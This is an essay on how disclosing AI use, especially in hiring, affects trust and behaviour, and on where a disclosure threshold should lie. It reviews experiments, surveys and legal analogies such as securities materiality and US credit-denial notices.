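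In advertising, people's reactions depend partly on what they expected. MediaCat UK reports an analysis of eight studies in which AI disclosures cut click-through rates by 2.23 percentage points. The effect was larger for handmade products and smaller for brands that emphasised the efficiency of machines. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) cites another advertising study that found both positive and negative effects.

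### Decisions about people

Job applicants who distrust AI have more to lose by not applying than readers do by putting down an article they distrust. *Behavioral Responses to Algorithmic Matching* (Bana and Boudreau, 2023) provides the best field evidence on whether applicants are put off. The researchers emailed job recommendations to 4,534 students at a US university, and chose at random whether to credit the employer, an AI algorithm or neither. Either credit was truthful, because employers had chosen keywords and software had searched for matching profiles.

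Mentioning AI lowered the share of students who clicked on the job by 2.3 percentage points, compared with an average click rate of 8.2%. Mentioning the employer had almost no effect. The recommendations were equally good in every group, so the students were responding only to the information about AI.

The students may have been responding to worse odds rather than expressing dislike, since a student might reasonably suppose that software can invite far more candidates than a manager can. The first version of the paper found that students outside science and engineering drove the effect, and interpreted this as a sign of aversion. The later version, *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, puts more weight on what job-seekers expected about competition and the quality of the match. The distinction matters because getting used to AI may reduce people's distaste for it but should not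 change a correct belief about the odds.

Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke (2026), in *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, varied how much AI was involved. They had 1,191 people in Britain write short job applications and decide whether to enter them in a contest. Entrants received £16 if an evaluator ranked them first of four and nothing otherwise, while those who stayed out received £4. Someone who cared only about the average payoff would therefore enter if they thought they had more than a 25% chance of winning.

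| Who scored the applications | Men who applied | Women who applied |
|---|---|---|
| A human alone | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| A human who had seen the AI's score | 32.4% | 31.0% |
| An AI that had seen the human's score | 31.0% | 29.8% |
| An AI alone | 30.0% | 28.8% |

Applications fell slightly as AI's role grew. When a human had the final say, the drop was small enough that it could have been due to chance for both men and women. The participants knew exactly what role the AI would play, which real applicants rarely do.

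Some people would rather have AI make the decision. *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) found that a majority of participants chose an algorithm over a human to redistribute money. HKUST (2026), a university in Hong Kong, described six experiments in which more than 2,500 people imagined workplace disputes. Participants accepted negative judgments more readily from AI because they saw it as less emotional and more impartial.

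For others, the result mattered more than who or what produced it. In *AI-Based Decision Making*, Esch, Fares and colleagues told each of 329 participants either that a lecturer had allocated their university course topics or that an AI had. The process was the same in both cases, and people's reactions depended on whether they got a topic they wanted.

### Which uses people want to know about

About two-thirds of Americans told the Pew Research Center in 2023 that they wouldn't want to apply to an employer that uses AI to help make hiring decisions. The question covered almost any AI involvement, so the result is a poor guide to where to set a disclosure threshold. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) made 1,919 US job-seekers weigh trade-offs. They showed each person eight pairs of hiring systems with randomly varied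 features and asked which system in each pair they would rather face.

| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance that a job-seeker chose it |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 points |
| Wrong rejections of qualified people fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 points |
| AI screens first and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 points |
| A human reviews the case again after a rejection | 15.6 points |
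| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 points |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 points |

To job-seekers, having a human decide was worth about as much as cutting wrongful rejections by two-thirds. But they barely distinguished between a human who decides on every applicant and one who decides only on those the AI lets through. The gap was three points, and it didn't widen when the AI made more mistakes.

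This difference matters most to applicant A, whose file nobody opened. Many applicants seem to take "a human decides" as reassurance without asking which applications the human sees. An employer could therefore write a true and comforting notice that doesn't tell A which applications the human sees.

None of these experiments varied both the stakes of a decision and AI's share of it, so they can't show which matters more to people. The hiring studies suggest that AI's share matters when the stakes stay the same. Schilke and Reimann expect higher stakes to increase the trust penalty, but haven't tested this.

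People seem to judge AI use in images by its consequences as well as its extent. LeeYouk (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, interviewed two creators and four viewers before designing a system for crediting AI in social media posts. P6, a creator of finance content for Instagram, considered removing an object with AI to be routine editing because anyone can do it by hand in Photoshop. P6 had also used AI to adapt images to a page layout without disclosing it, but became less sure about exempting routine edits from disclosure after discussing how people could misuse them. One viewer applied different standards to art and news, and another distinguished technical adjustments from invented information.

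LeeYouk asks whether the threshold should depend on the tool, the degree of automation, or the change to the scene. The EU's draft icons mostly describe the degree of automation. P6's comparison with Photoshop is a good argument against basing the threshold on the tool, but it doesn't show that the edit is harmless. Whichever tool the editor used, removing a lamp post from a street photograph probably changes nothing important, while removing a soldier could change what the picture is evidence of.

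People also struggle to apply such categories consistently. LeeYouk later had 15 creators label the same fully AI-generated picture of an airstrike. Nine called it a simulated scene, two an extended scene and two a visual enhancement. One said it simulated a public figure, and one chose "audio cleanup".

### Whether people read notices and act on them

Justice Marshall worried that trivial disclosures would bury the important ones, and the same could happen with AI notices. These experiments can't show how quickly people would tire of the notices, because no one was sent them repeatedly over months. Bana and Boudreau's figures give some idea of how many people might read even one. Of all the students, 8.2% clicked, compared with 20% of those who opened the email, which implies that about 41% opened it. That email offered paid work, so fewer people would probably open a standard notice about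 data processing.

If the trust penalty fades over time, people may have come to accept AI, or they may have stopped reading the notices. Trust would recover in either case, so researchers would also need to test whether people remember what was in the notices.

Labels can also mislead people about unlabelled content. LeeYouk cites an experiment in which AI labels made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI-generated images, but more receptive to false claims with human-made images. People also became more sceptical of true claims with labelled images. An applicant who usually gets AI notices might similarly assume that an employer who sends none has people read every application. That assumption will be wrong more often if the threshold for disclosure is higher.

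There is little evidence that learning that AI was involved makes people more likely to challenge a decision. The research organisation RAND surveyed people about harmful decisions by humans and algorithms. According to the news report *Sue an algorithm?*, 24.6% of participants in the job-rejection scenario were willing to sue after an AI decision and 27.5% after a human one. About 48% were willing to complain, appeal or join a class action over the AI decision. The rejection was hypothetical, and far fewer people would probably act in real life. Participants judged the algorithm more harshly, but this didn't make them more willing to sue.

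Notices of credit denial suggest a more useful design. A US lender that refuses someone credit must give specific reasons or explain how to ask for them. If it relied on a credit report, it must also name the agency that supplied the report and mention the right to dispute errors. The notice reaches people after they have been refused and gives them something specific to check, which a sentence such as "we use AI in recruitment" does not do for a job applicant. Colorado's notice after an adverse decision works in much the same way as the credit notice.

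Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt found that job-seekers valued an appeal to a human about equally whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified people. They may want to be heard as well as to correct a mistake, though some may doubt that appeals work when a system is bad. Either way, they must receive the notice before they can use the right to appeal.

Employers who disclose their use of AI should be careful about also claiming that it is unbiased. The University of Kansas' *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows* describes a mock application exercise with nearly 250 people. Applicants didn't believe such claims, which could even cause resentment.

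### The reward for calling AI use immaterial

If disclosing AI use lowers trust, people who use AI have a reason not to disclose it. The main deterrent to hiding it is the risk of getting caught, since Schilke and Reimann found that trust falls further when a third party exposes someone's AI use than when that person discloses it.

Suppose an employer loses *d* in trust if it discloses its use of AI and *e* if it stays silent and is exposed, and the chance of exposure is *p*. If undetected silence loses no trust, staying silent loses less trust on average than disclosing whenever *p* × *e* is less than *d*. If exposure loses one and a half times as much trust as disclosure, that is true whenever the chance of exposure is below two-thirds. Few employers face a higher risk than that, which may help explain New York City's missing notices. A fine makes exposure worse for the employer, but it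 doesn't help much if the regulator rarely catches anyone.

An employer with 1,000 applicants for 10 posts may not mind if disclosing its use of AI deters some of them, but it can't choose which ones. In the experiment by Irlenbusch and colleagues, the AI gave women who disliked competing the highest scores of any group when it judged alone. Yet only 19% of these women applied when they knew the AI would judge alone, compared with 23% when a human judged alone.

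Most people who under-disclose AI use probably aren't deliberately lying. SciELO's *The transparency paradox when using generative AI in academic research* (2025) reports that surprisingly few researchers declare their AI use, despite strong agreement that they should. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* cites a survey of 777 researchers in which possible reasons for not disclosing included believing that the use was appropriate and that using AI had become normal. P6 thought the edits were minor, but also feared that viewers would see an AI label, assume the whole post was artificial and scroll past. Someone in that position has a strong interest in concluding that an edit is immaterial, and can sincerely believe it.

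A materiality threshold lets employers act on this motive. As in New York City, an employer can avoid sending a notice by deciding that something else mattered more than the score. A rival that judges the same tool more strictly sends the notice and is left at a disadvantage. A mandatory rule should reduce that disadvantage by making everyone disclose, but it can't if each employer applies the threshold leniently to itself.

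People can also disclose selectively. LeeYouk warns that a creator could admit to removing a small object while hiding that AI had generated the whole image. The employer in the hiring example could announce that AI helps write its letters without mentioning the ranking.

How someone describes the AI's role can matter even when the reader is also an AI. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) tested AI systems that review research papers. None penalised authors for disclosing AI assistance, some penalised them for disclosing that an AI agent had run the experiments while they reviewed its work, and all penalised them for disclosing that AI had done all the work. Authors who expect such a reviewer therefore have a reason to describe even extensive AI involvement as "assistance".

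The problem may also sustain itself. Schilke and Reimann found that part of the penalty arises because AI use seems unusual, and they expect the penalty to shrink as AI use becomes routine. But if most people who use AI don't disclose it, those who do will still seem unusual.

### Whether dislike can make AI use material

One objection to relying on these reactions is that people may dislike AI for bad reasons. If applicants disliked being assessed by women, that would not justify requiring employers to disclose the recruiter's sex. Dislike can also lead people to choose badly for themselves. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an AI interviewer, a human interviewer or a choice between them. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. AI-led interviews increased job offers by 12%, so an applicant who avoided them on principle might have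 reduced their chance of a job.

The objection is strongest for the rejection letters. If a lower opinion of the sender were enough to require disclosure, the employer would have to disclose even a model that only typed the result, and the law would cover almost any use of AI.

The reply is that materiality in securities law doesn't depend on whether investors have good reasons for what they care about. A company that misses a forecast by three cents may be just as sound as before, but the miss can be material because investors treat it as important. By the same reasoning, if most applicants want to be told when nobody read their application, a regulator shouldn't dismiss that preference as prejudice just because the software ranks people well.

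This reply is partly persuasive. Securities law largely takes investors' concerns as given, but only those of a reasonable investor, who wants to make money. Courts can therefore ignore an investor's dislike of the chief executive's accent. The SEC's staff treat an expected market reaction as evidence of materiality but don't let managers rely on it alone. Surveys of applicants could similarly serve as evidence of what matters to them, which a regulator would still have to assess.

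It would help to look at what people could do with the information. The students who ignored an AI recommendation because they expected more competition were using the information to judge their chances, much as an investor would. If A learned that a ranking tool was the reason nobody opened the file, A could correct an error or ask a person to read it. Learning that a model wrote the letter would let A do little except think less of the employer. That might still matter to someone deciding whether to apply there again, but the case for requiring a notice about the letter is much weaker.

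Most surveys can't separate these reactions, because respondents can say they would like to know without having to act on it. A better test would be to send real applicants different notices, give them all the same right to a human review, and compare how many use it.
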